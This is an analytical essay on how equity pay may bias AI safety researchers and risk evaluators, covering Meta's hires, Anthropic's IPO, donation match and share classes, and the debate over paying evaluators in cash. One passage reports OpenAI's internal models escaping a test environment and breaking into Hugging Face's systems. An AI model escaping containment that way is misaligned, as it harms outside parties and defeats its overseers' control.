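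Meta hired some people for safety work. Summer Yue joined from Scale AI in July 2025 to work on alignment and safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025), which misspells her surname. At Scale she had been vice president of research and director of safety and standards, according to IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*. She moved after Wang, her former employer, so the wish to keep working with him may have mattered as much as pay.

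The largest safety hire came a year later, in June 2026, when Meta recruited Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three of the founders of the start-up Virtue AI, and other members of its team. Virtue made tools that attack AI systems to find weaknesses and block harmful behaviour while they run. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to strengthen the security of its AI agents and did not disclose the terms. At least one other company was also interested in buying Virtue, according to 雷峰网's *为什么是 Virtue AI？*.

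Meta let the Virtue recruits go about four months after they joined. In *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, Gold (2026) reports that Stone blamed clashing working styles and said Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and the risks of frontier models. Virtue had previously worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST, the US government's standards institute. When one lab hires a team like this, its competitors and the government may lose a supplier of safety testing, even if the team keeps doing similar work.

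These accounts cannot show whether safety researchers' pay rose as fast as everyone else's. They give no figures for Yue or the Virtue team, and the reports of OpenAI's bonuses do not separate safety researchers from other staff.

Broader changes at OpenAI probably affected its safety staff too. The company ended the vesting cliff for new employees, and average pay at its British subsidiary more than doubled in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026). That average includes other jobs, so it is only a rough guide to safety researchers' pay.

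## Anthropic: equity in a company founded over safety

Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, would not match the offers that Meta made to Anthropic employees in 2025. Many of its first employees cared more about the dangers of AI than about money when they joined, and its stock then made a large number of them extremely rich. If equity has little effect on people with strong convictions about safety, that should be visible at Anthropic.

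### Early staff and how the company pays

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

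Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, so it appealed to people already working on AI safety. Most of its early employees came from that field. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruists had come to see AI as one of the most neglected threats to humanity, and Anthropic gave them a way to work on that threat.

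The founders had similar interests. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Jared Kaplan says that he and another founder, Dario Amodei, spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's pay policy in a 2025 interview on the *Big Technology* podcast, after Meta had begun its recruiting campaign. The company assigns each recruit to a level and does not negotiate over it. Amodei thought it would be unfair to pay one person many times more than an equally able colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg had happened to choose them. He also thought Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, and that this could not be done with money.

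The policy also has a practical advantage. If Anthropic had matched a $100 million offer for one researcher, everyone else at the same level would have had a reason to seek an outside offer.

It equalises pay only on the day of the grant, though. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and that Anthropic went public at $83 a share. Someone who joined when the shares were worth $3 made far more than a colleague at the same level who joined when they were worth $60. The rising share price therefore produced the kind of pay gap between peers that Amodei had refused to create by bidding.

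Anthropic's rapid growth also makes it hard to say what people gave up by turning Meta down. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. The listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, 24 times as much. Before accounting for new shares issued in between, $5 million of Anthropic stock in March 2025 would have been worth about $120 million at the listing. Those who stayed may have been loyal to the mission, but anyone who expected even part of that growth also had a good financial reason to stay.

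Anthropic does not ask people to accept low salaries for the sake of the mission. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that in August 2026 the company advertised salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. Even without stock, that is more than twice the $150,000 charity salary used in the earlier examples.

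### The donation match

Anthropic matches its employees' stock donations, on terms that depend on when they joined. For staff who joined by 2024, it gives three shares for every share they donate, on up to half of their stock. For later hires, it gives one share for every share donated, on up to a quarter of their stock. Employees who pledged under the older terms have kept those terms.

The table compares two employees who each have $20 million of stock and give as much as the company will match.

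| | Joined by 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's gift | $10 million | $5 million |
| Company's match | $30 million | $5 million |
| Total for charity | $40 million | $10 million |
| Stock the employee keeps | $10 million | $15 million |

The early employee directs twice as much money to charity as their whole holding was worth, and still keeps $10 million.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part. It cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would require about $53 billion in matching shares. Both figures assume a share price of $95.

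These numbers imply an average match of $2.30 for each dollar pledged. If the company matches every pledge in full, roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must come from people on the older, three-to-one terms. Early recruits therefore account for most of the giving, partly because they own more stock and partly because each dollar they pledge gets a larger match.

Half the staff are taking part, but at the listing price their pledges come to about $20 billion, or under a tenth of estimated staff wealth. Taking part does not necessarily mean giving away half of what one owns. Some employees may have given away shares already, and others may be waiting until they can sell.

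Shareholders pay for the match, because Anthropic issues new shares to fund it. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) reported that figures Anthropic gave prospective investors before the listing included a large non-cash expense for this giving. At $95 a share, a $53 billion match is about 560 million shares, or roughly 3% of the company. An employee with $20 million of stock bears about $600,000 of the cost, whether or not they donate. The match doesn't dilute anyone's voting control, because the company pays it in Class N shares, which normally carry no votes.

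The match is likely to affect all three choices that equity can influence. It has a sorting effect because only recruits who intend to give benefit from it, and they benefit a great deal. An effective altruist choosing between Anthropic and another lab with equally valuable stock had a strong reason to prefer Anthropic, at least until 2024.

It can also make leaving harder for people who might otherwise move to a charity. Suppose an early employee has $5 million of unvested stock and plans to donate half, and the company matches only vested stock. Leaving would cost the employee $2.5 million and the causes they support $10 million. That $10 million would pay 66 charity researchers $150,000 each for a year. An employee who cares only about doing good might reasonably decide to stay, even if they would be more useful at the charity.

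The effect on judgement is less obvious, because donating stock with a match may reduce greed as a motive for protecting the share price while giving generous people a new one. Without any donation, a 10% fall in the share price costs someone with $20 million of stock $2 million. If they have pledged half of it on the older terms and nobody has sold the pledged shares yet, the same fall costs them $1 million and their chosen charities $4 million. Someone who values the charities' money as much as their own then has $5 million at stake instead of $2 million.

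Some people will feel this more strongly than others. A donor who thinks a particular model could cause a catastrophe is unlikely to keep quiet for the sake of a grant to a malaria charity. The danger is greater in ordinary, uncertain decisions, such as whether a worrying test result justifies a month's delay.

### The founders' pledge and the company's own fund

Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth about $112 billion at the listing price. That is more than the employees' pledges and the match combined. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued that AI could concentrate wealth enough to "break society" and that rich people had an obligation to help prevent this.

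The pledge is not binding. According to Canelakes, Anthropic's filing describes it as a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided the timing, the amounts or the recipients. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes.

Each founder held between 237 million and 241 million shares after the offering, worth about $19.9 billion at $83 a share. A founder who keeps the pledge in full would still have about $4 billion, a very large financial interest in the company. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost that founder $400 million. Each founder also sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million. That was under 2% of their shares, but enough to make them financially secure whatever happens to the rest.

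Anthropic has also given 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it owns. The fund was worth about $74 billion on November 23. The board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported was the $83 listing price. The first step would come at $124.50 a share, 42% above the November 23 price. If the board added the shares then, the fund would roughly double in value, with about $105 billion in original shares and $42 billion in new ones.

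This arrangement links charity to commercial success more tightly than the employee match does. Anyone at Anthropic who wants the fund to do good has a reason to want a higher share price. Canelakes adds that the company has not said when the fund will start distributing money.

Most of the employees' gifts will also take time to reach charities. Many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which let donors commit money to charity now and choose the recipients later, with no minimum yearly payout. Safety organisations hope to receive some of this money, and its effect on them is a separate question from its effect on the donors.

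### The November 2026 listing

On November 18, 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had advertised, and raised a record $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then bought more shares, which brought the total raised to about $93.5 billion.

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held equity worth an estimated $232 billion at the listing price, an average of about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The article also cites a CNBC estimate that at least 400 early recruits had $100 million or more.

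This average could be very misleading if the total included the founders. The seven founders, with $19.9 billion each, together have $139 billion. Subtracting that from $232 billion would leave $93 billion for everyone else, or about $17.5 million each.

However, the total almost certainly excludes the founders. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, describes the $44 million as the average for staff who are not founders. The article also puts the combined wealth of employees and founders at $433 billion, at $97.17 a share. At $83 a share, that would be about $370 billion, and subtracting the founders' $139 billion leaves $231 billion.

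The awards that Cameron lists support the same conclusion. At $83 a share, 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91 are worth about $144 billion, and 1.1 billion other awards add about $91 billion, for a total of $235 billion before counting any of the founders' shares. This also suggests that the $232 billion is an estimate of the value of employees' stock awards, not of cash they hold. It is before tax, and some of the awards may not have vested.

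The average is still a poor guide to what a typical employee held. Hill, a private-markets investment firm, estimated that up to 2,800 staff had more than $10 million and that 598 non-founders had at least $100 million. If so, nearly half the staff had less than $10 million, and the median holding was only a little more than that, or roughly a quarter of the average.

| Group | Estimated holding at $83 a share |
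|---|---|
| Each founder | about $19.9 billion |
| 400 to 598 early employees | $100 million or more |
| About 2,200 other employees | $10 million to $100 million |
| About 2,500 other employees | less than $10 million |
| Average, excluding founders | about $44 million |

None of these estimates separates safety researchers from other staff. But since many early employees came from the safety community, safety researchers are probably overrepresented among the richest people in the table.

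Lock-up terms initially kept staff from selling most of this stock. Fore reports that they could sell up to 10% on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's results for 2026. An employee with $10 million of vested stock could sell $1 million at once and $3.5 million after the results.

Lock-ups for most holders last up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, but could end sooner, after first-quarter results. The founders have agreed to wait up to a year, though they can sell part of their holdings after about six months.

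The share price fell from $97.17 at the first day's close to $87.64 on November 23, two trading days later, reducing the average employee's holding from about $51 million to about $46 million. That $5 million is more than 30 years of pay at the example charity salary, and employees could have avoided only a small part of the loss by selling. Their shares were still worth far more than most of them had paid or would pay for them.

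The judgement effect is probably strongest in the months before May 2027, because staff know what their stock is worth every day but most cannot yet sell much of it. If a safety problem delayed an important model and cut the price by 10%, the average employee would lose more than $4 million. Once staff can sell freely, those who worry about this can invest elsewhere.

### What staff can vote on

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI now is, and its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It also separates voting power from ownership to an unusual degree. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), its listing created five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*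 (2026), which it filed with US regulators in October.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | None |
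| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |

Class E stock gives employees a vote but no money. Their wealth comes from ordinary shares, options and stock units. Presumably an employee who has sold all of those could still vote their Class E stock, so staff would not have to keep a financial stake in Anthropic to have a say in it.

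Employees cannot use Class E to choose directors in the ordinary way or to approve the release of a model. The filing's cover page says only that they vote on limited matters. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If so, the employees' vote matters most when the founders and the trust disagree.

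The trust exists to make sure that Anthropic balances profit with its public purpose. It can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested", which means that they have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

Having no stake protects trustees from the judgement effect, but not from every kind of influence. Trustees who consult the company about new members may end up with colleagues who think much like its leaders. They also depend on the company for most of what they know about its models. And someone with nothing to gain from Anthropic's success may not have the time or expertise to challenge its technical staff.

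One of Mowshowitz's concerns is expertise, because he thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety. Its appointments have included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, whom Anthropic praised for his understanding of economic disruption. Such a person could be very good at judging whether managers are honest or a policy is fair to workers, but deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to train takes different knowledge. Trustees can ask for advice on such decisions.

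The staff vote partly undoes the separation between money and control. If Mowshowitz is right, employees could decide the matter when the trust's directors want to halt the release of a profitable model and the founders disagree. At the listing price, those employees' stakes in the company averaged $44 million. The Harvard Law Review chapter on OpenAI argued that staff with equity had acquired too much power over a mission-driven company. Anthropic's rules give its employees some of the power that OpenAI's employees gained in 2023 by threatening to resign.

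There is a reasonable case for giving employees a vote on whether to overrule the trust. Employees often know more than trustees about how dangerous a model is, and many of Anthropic's employees joined because they worried about such dangers. The vote also limits the founders, who would need their staff's support to overrule the trust. If the founders wanted to abandon a safety commitment, employees could refuse to help them. How the staff would vote depends on who they are, and that is likely to change as the company grows.

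Public investors have less influence than any of these groups. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick profits but also concentrates authority in very few people. The founders remain the most powerful of them because their Class F share gives them a majority of the votes on general matters. Unlike the trustees, they also have about $20 billion each at stake.

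### Has growth weakened the safety culture?

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The company's spokesperson replied that Anthropic had set out to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, and remained true to that vision.

The former employees describe what it was like to work at Anthropic, while the spokesperson describes the company's aims and its influence on the industry. Anthropic could have pushed its rivals to be more careful and still have become a place where fewer people think about safety every day.

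Growth alone could have caused this. Suppose 200 of a lab's first 300 employees joined because of safety, but only one in ten of its next 5,000 did. The lab would then have 700 safety-minded employees, more than three times as many as before, but their share of the staff would have fallen from 67% to 13%. Early employees would be right to feel that the culture had changed, even if the company truthfully said that more employees than ever cared about safety.

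Anthropic's vacancies are consistent with this. Of the more than 500 jobs it was advertising in August 2026, about 90 were in sales, just over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. A company with many large customers needs salespeople, who may have no particular view about AI risk when they join.

Amodei has also reportedly said he worries that the enormous financial rewards could make it harder to keep employees committed to the mission. According to an Axios report that Fore cites, Anthropic has begun asking job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result.

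One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had answered honestly and said they would not be happy. That seems a decent answer, since someone can regret losing a fortune and still think the decision was right. The question is a weak filter because the desired answer is obvious and anyone can give it. Some candidates pay more than $4,000 for coaching before their interviews. A person who cares only about the stock has the strongest incentive to prepare a convincing reply, so the question probably screens out some honest people along with the careless ones.

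It may still be useful as a warning. Someone who heard in the interview that the stock might go to zero for safety reasons will be less surprised, and perhaps less resentful, if the company later makes a costly decision.

The harshest criticism comes from outside the company and has little to do with pay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed." More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, calling for a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human help.

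Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this kind of self-improvement. He also thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A filing written for investors is a poor guide to what staff believe, because lawyers write much of it and it has to reassure people about to buy shares. But if the company cannot survive without automating its own research, competition would push it to do so even if its employees owned no stock.

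Anthropic grew very quickly, faced strong competitors and made its staff rich over the same few years, so it is difficult to blame equity for the change in culture. The early employees also complicate the argument that wealth makes people defend the company. They have the most stock, so by that argument they should defend it most, yet Evan Hubinger, one of its senior researchers, publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning.

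One person's statement doesn't settle the question, and early employees who lost confidence in Anthropic may already have left. Anthropic's records would allow a better test, because safety researchers who joined in 2022 and 2026 might have similar views about AI but equity holdings that differ by a factor of 20.

### Will staff leave?

Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question on the day of the listing. It is too early to tell from the first few weeks of trading whether employees will leave, because most have been able to sell only a small part of their stock.

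A lock-up does not itself keep anyone at the company. An employee who resigns normally loses only their unvested stock, and can sell their vested stock on the same release dates as everyone else. The lock-up still matters because people who want to start a company, fund a charity or live without a salary need cash first, and many of them will not have much until spring 2027.

Unvested stock should also give people who are already rich less reason to stay. Suppose two employees each have $5 million of unvested stock, but one has $1 million of other wealth and the other has $20 million. Staying until everything vests would multiply the first person's wealth by six and the second person's by only 1.25. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same, as in the earlier examples, the stock gives the first employee about eight times as much reason to stay.

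Early employees are the most likely to be in the second position and the most likely to have joined over safety. The listing may therefore make leaving easiest for the people whose departure would change Anthropic's culture most. Some could work for a charity or a government institute for the rest of their lives without needing a salary. Others may stay to influence what the company does, which they can now do without fear of losing their jobs. The donation match is a reason to stay for anyone with a lot of unvested stock to give.

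A few well-known resignations would not show an exodus, because a company with 5,300 employees would lose about ten people a week if 10% of staff left in an ordinary year. It will be more useful to compare departures before and after the release that follows the 2026 results, and again after the middle of May. If equity had been keeping safety researchers at the company, they should leave at a higher rate once they can sell, and more of them should go to organisations that offer no equity.

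## The proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash

Frontier labs rely partly on their own employees to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release. These employees usually hold the lab's stock, so a warning could cost them money. In 2024 Adam Scholl proposed that labs pay risk evaluators in cash instead of stock. His short post, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work.

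### The argument and an example

Scholl's case rests on four claims:

1. Risk evaluators at AI labs receive much of their pay in equity.
2. An adverse finding can stop a lab from building or releasing a model, which would probably lower the value of that equity.
3. People who stand to lose a lot of money judge ambiguous evidence badly.
4. Cash pay removes the stake, because a finding can't change the value of money already paid.

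The post says little about ambiguous evidence, but a commenter addressed it in a later discussion. The commenter wrote that people are so bad at measuring AI risk that it will rarely be obvious in a particular case that disaster is coming or that a given step would prevent it. Even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are that unclear.

If a finding cut the share price by 5%, an evaluator with $20 million of stock would lose $1 million, while one with $20 million in cash would lose nothing. The loss is more than six years of pay at the $150,000 charity salary in the earlier examples. A holding of $20 million is less than half the average at Anthropic when it listed.

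Only a serious finding would be likely to lower the share price by 5%. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a fall of that size would have cut its value by $88 billion, roughly what the company raised by listing. Share prices fall for many other reasons, and Anthropic's fell by about a tenth over the next two trading days. But nobody on the safety team can prevent a market fall, while an evaluator can avoid the loss a warning would cause by not giving the warning.

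Equity can also be a reason for caution, because accidents are expensive. In July 2026 OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

Suppose a warning would cut the share price by 5%, while silence leaves a 10% chance of an accident that cuts it by 30%. Silence then costs shareholders 3% on average, so a selfish evaluator who owns shares keeps quiet. If the chance of an accident is 20%, silence costs 6% and the same evaluator speaks up. Equity gives evaluators a good reason to catch dangers that would hurt the company. The conflict of interest arises over dangers that would mostly hurt other people, or appear only after the evaluator had sold the shares.

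### Experiments on financial stakes and honest judgement

Someone with a stake might see a danger and hide it, or might sincerely fail to see it. Laboratory experiments suggest that sincere mistakes are common.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same papers from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded and could earn a small bonus for accuracy. The students playing the motorcyclist guessed higher amounts than those playing the driver.

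When students learned their roles only after reading the papers, the two sides' guesses were much closer. Only 6% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their roles from the start. Students who knew their roles seem to have interpreted the evidence in their own favour as they read it. They had no reason to do this deliberately, since a biased guess made the bonus less likely.

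A lab's evaluators always know which side they are on before they see the test results. But they could leave less room for a favourable reading by writing down in advance which results would count as dangerous. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for outside evaluators, who would record their questions and methods before testing and justify any later changes.

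*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that merely being affiliated with an interested party shifted people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. This only partly supports Scholl's proposal. It supports his view that honest people can be biased, but an evaluator paid in cash is still affiliated with the lab and works alongside the people who built the model.

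These experiments used small payments and ordinary participants. Millions of dollars might produce a larger bias, while professional experience and a reputation to protect might reduce it. Kalkar and colleagues point out, though, that forensic science had to develop safeguards because skill and good intentions did not make examiners immune to bias. The experiments make it plausible that financial stakes affect judgement at AI labs, but we can't infer the size of the effect from them.

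### Could equity make a warning more convincing?

One commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* supported the proposal but also gave two arguments against it. An evaluator whose warning lowers the value of their own stock sends a costly signal, which is believable because the evaluator loses money by sending it. Colleagues may also be more willing to accept bad news from someone who shares their losses than from someone paid differently, who might seem to belong to a rival camp.

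Another commenter replied that a lab should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk and then do it. This commenter argued that a lab's system for managing risk is already broken if its response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much the warning cost the evaluator. The first commenter agreed but did not expect labs to have a system that good.

Suppose a lab faces 20 real dangers. Cash-paid evaluators report 18 of them, and managers act on half of those reports, so the lab deals with nine dangers. Evaluators with stock report only 14. The lab then deals with about ten dangers if managers act on 70% of those reports, but only about eight if they act on 60%. Scholl's rule is therefore most useful where evaluators are reluctant to give warnings. It may do little good, or even harm, if managers are reluctant to act on them.

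A commenter in the later discussion thought that an employee who stood to lose money alongside colleagues could find it easier to persuade them, but that people who address the public should have no stake. Outsiders find it hard to tell what is good for a lab, and many already suspect that talk of human extinction is marketing. Jacob Coxon's warning was easier to believe because he had given up his unvested Anthropic stock, but an evaluator who wants to keep both the job and the shares can't do the same.

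### The exchange over Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher and writer who had spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He also thought that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the AI race on its own, and recommending this could cost a shareholder more than almost any other recommendation.

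He acknowledged that equity could distort his views and planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its stock lose value. Scholl asked in the comments why he was comfortable taking the equity at all. Scholl thought that avoiding such a stake was one of the most basic precautions for someone in that kind of job.

An Anthropic employee who held equity replied that he had pushed internally for things that would cost the company money and had never noticed his shares influencing the decision. He thought his social and professional surroundings distorted his views far more. He guessed that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco could easily have ten times as much influence as equity on how someone thinks about these questions. He also thought the good he could do by giving the money away justified any remaining bias.

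Someone else replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt him, but remained confident in his own case.

His introspection is weak evidence, since the students in the lawsuit experiment presumably did not notice their bias either. His point about social surroundings is stronger, and the finding that affiliation alone shifts judgement supports it. People can absorb fears from colleagues without owning any shares, and Coxon gave Axios a possible example. At Anthropic, he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that could help to justify pushing ahead.

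But a larger bias is not a good reason to keep a smaller one. A lab can change an evaluator's pay with a new contract more easily than it can change who the evaluator's friends are. Another commenter argued that people in Carlsmith's position should refuse equity and also make an explicit plan for dealing with social pressure.

Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now and keep the question open. He agreed that it created a real conflict of interest, since it could bias his judgement and what was best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. Refusing the stock would also show outsiders that he did not have this particular bias. He weighed these concerns against the good he could do by donating the money and against personal reasons such as security, helping his family, possibly having children, and the freedom to choose later jobs or fund his own projects. He added that a cash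 salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

Equity could make a risk evaluator more independent later, but only after he sells it. Until then, the wealth that might let him leave depends on the success of the company he may need to criticise.

### Why pledging the shares does not remove the conflict

The Anthropic employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half his equity to charity. As with the donation match, such a pledge halves the donor's personal loss when the share price falls, but a donor who values the charities' money as much as his own still has at least as much at stake as he did before the pledge.

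The employee also thought that his own shares added only about 1% to his altruistic reasons for wanting Anthropic to succeed, because his colleagues planned to give to similar causes and had together pledged far more than he had. At the listing price, Anthropic employees had pledged about $20 billion of stock, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost charities $1 billion even if he had never owned a share.

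This also weakens Scholl's claim that cash pay removes the stake. A cash-paid evaluator who hopes colleagues' donations will fund important work still has a reason to want a high share price. That reason may be weaker than a personal stake, because most people feel the loss of their own money, or of a gift they planned themselves, more than a fall in a large common pool. The reason largely disappears once the charities have sold the donated shares and invested the proceeds elsewhere.

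### Four ways to change how evaluators are paid

In his reply, Carlsmith separated four policies that are easy to confuse. They would remove the stake for different people and affect recruitment differently.

| Policy | Who would have no equity | Who might turn the job down |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for everyone | All staff, including leaders | People who expect the lab's value to soar |
| Cash of equal value for safety staff | Safety staff | Safety researchers who expect the lab's value to soar |
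| Lower pay for safety staff | Safety staff, if the cut is their equity | People who care about both safety and money |
| Voluntary refusal of equity | Only those who refuse | People who would feel pressed to refuse but can't afford to |

Paying everyone in cash is the only one of these policies that covers the executives who act on evaluators' reports. If only the safety staff give up equity, an honest warning may still go to a founder who holds nearly $20 billion of stock and would lose about $1 billion if its price fell 5%. Anthropic's trust, whose members hold no equity, reduces this problem.

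Paying everyone in cash would also be expensive. OpenAI's stock pay came to about $6 billion in 2025. But it spent about $7 billion buying shares from current and former staff in August 2026, so it can pay out that much cash at least once. If only one lab made this change, it would probably lose its most optimistic recruits to rivals that still offered stock.

Replacing equity with cash would cost much less for safety staff alone than for all staff. In the comments on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, one person estimated that mid-level researchers at large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. They put the cost of replacing this equity for 1,000 people at about $600 million a year. Others pointed out that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. Even at OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock per person, replacing the equity of 50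 evaluators would cost $75 million a year, or just over 1% of the company's stock pay.

The harder problem is deciding what "equal value" means. Anthropic's valuation rose 24-fold between March 2025 and its listing, so $1 million of stock would have grown to about $24 million, ignoring dilution. An evaluator who received $1 million in cash instead would have ended up with far less than colleagues at the same level. The lab could raise evaluators' cash pay to match the stock's gains, but their income would then depend on the share price again.

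Some recruits would accept less cash than the average value of the stock, because cash is safer. Suppose a recruit with $500,000 in savings can take stock that is equally likely to end up worth $2 million or $500,000, an average of $1.25 million. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same to this person, as in the earlier examples, about $1.08 million in cash would be just as attractive. Cash would also appeal more to people who doubt that the lab will dominate its industry, and a sceptical temperament may be useful in someone who has to look for the lab's mistakes.

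Paying safety staff less has the clearest drawback. On the figures above, someone earning $850,000 would earn about $283,000 without their equity, and could triple their income by moving to a team that makes models more capable. Carlsmith thought that many strong researchers were somewhat interested in safety but also cared about money. Lower pay would tend to push these researchers towards work on capabilities.

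Voluntary refusal involves the same loss of income but leaves the choice to each person. The people most likely to refuse are those with savings or very strong convictions, who may already be the least influenced by equity. Someone with little saved has more reason to accept the stock and would feel the loss of $1 million more sharply. A few refusals by prominent people could still help if they made the public more willing to trust those people's warnings.

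Any special rule for evaluators also requires a lab to decide who counts as one. A researcher who joins the evaluation team for a year might have to give up unvested stock and then negotiate a new grant when they leave the team. One commenter expected this to create a lot of friction, but thought labs should define who makes these decisions anyway.

The comments also contain two unusual ideas. One is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right and then give them a huge prize. This would exclude people without other income, and those who did take the job might look for money elsewhere, perhaps from someone who wanted a particular answer. The other is "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely brought enormous benefits to the world. It would give evaluators a better goal, but someone would have to judge whether AI had done this, and the payment might be decades away.

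### Fixed sales, blind trusts and disclosure

A lab could also keep paying evaluators in stock but require them to sell it on fixed dates. An evaluator who sold $20 million of stock in eight equal quarterly batches would have $10 million left after a year, and a 5% fall in the share price would then cost them $500,000. At a listed company, a schedule set in advance would also reduce the risk of insider trading charges, which an evaluator could face if they discovered an undisclosed danger and then chose to sell.

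Fixed sale dates create a smaller problem. If a damaging finding is ready a week before a $2.5 million sale, waiting a week to report it protects $125,000. A lab could prevent this by requiring people to sell their vested stock before they join an evaluation, but at an unlisted lab they might have to wait for a tender offer. They would also still be exposed through any unvested stock.

A blind trust puts someone's investments under an independent trustee, who does not tell the owner what the trust holds. This works poorly for an evaluator whose wealth is mostly in one company. An evaluator who puts $20 million of Anthropic stock into a trust knows what it holds at first, and becomes less certain only as the trustee sells. Requiring the trustee to sell everything at once would have nearly the same result as an ordinary sale.

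Sometimes even selling all of one's equity would not be enough. Holden Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. When he announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he would be writing about AI risk, a commenter guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was trying to convert equity into cash.

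Karnofsky replied that his wife was not planning to sell her whole stake. He wrote that the decision was hers and that the shares carried important voting rights. He also thought selling would make little difference, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company. He chose to disclose the conflict and let readers judge his arguments. His point about voting rights may be weaker since Anthropic's listing, which put the founders' majority of votes into a separate class of stock with no claim on the company's value.

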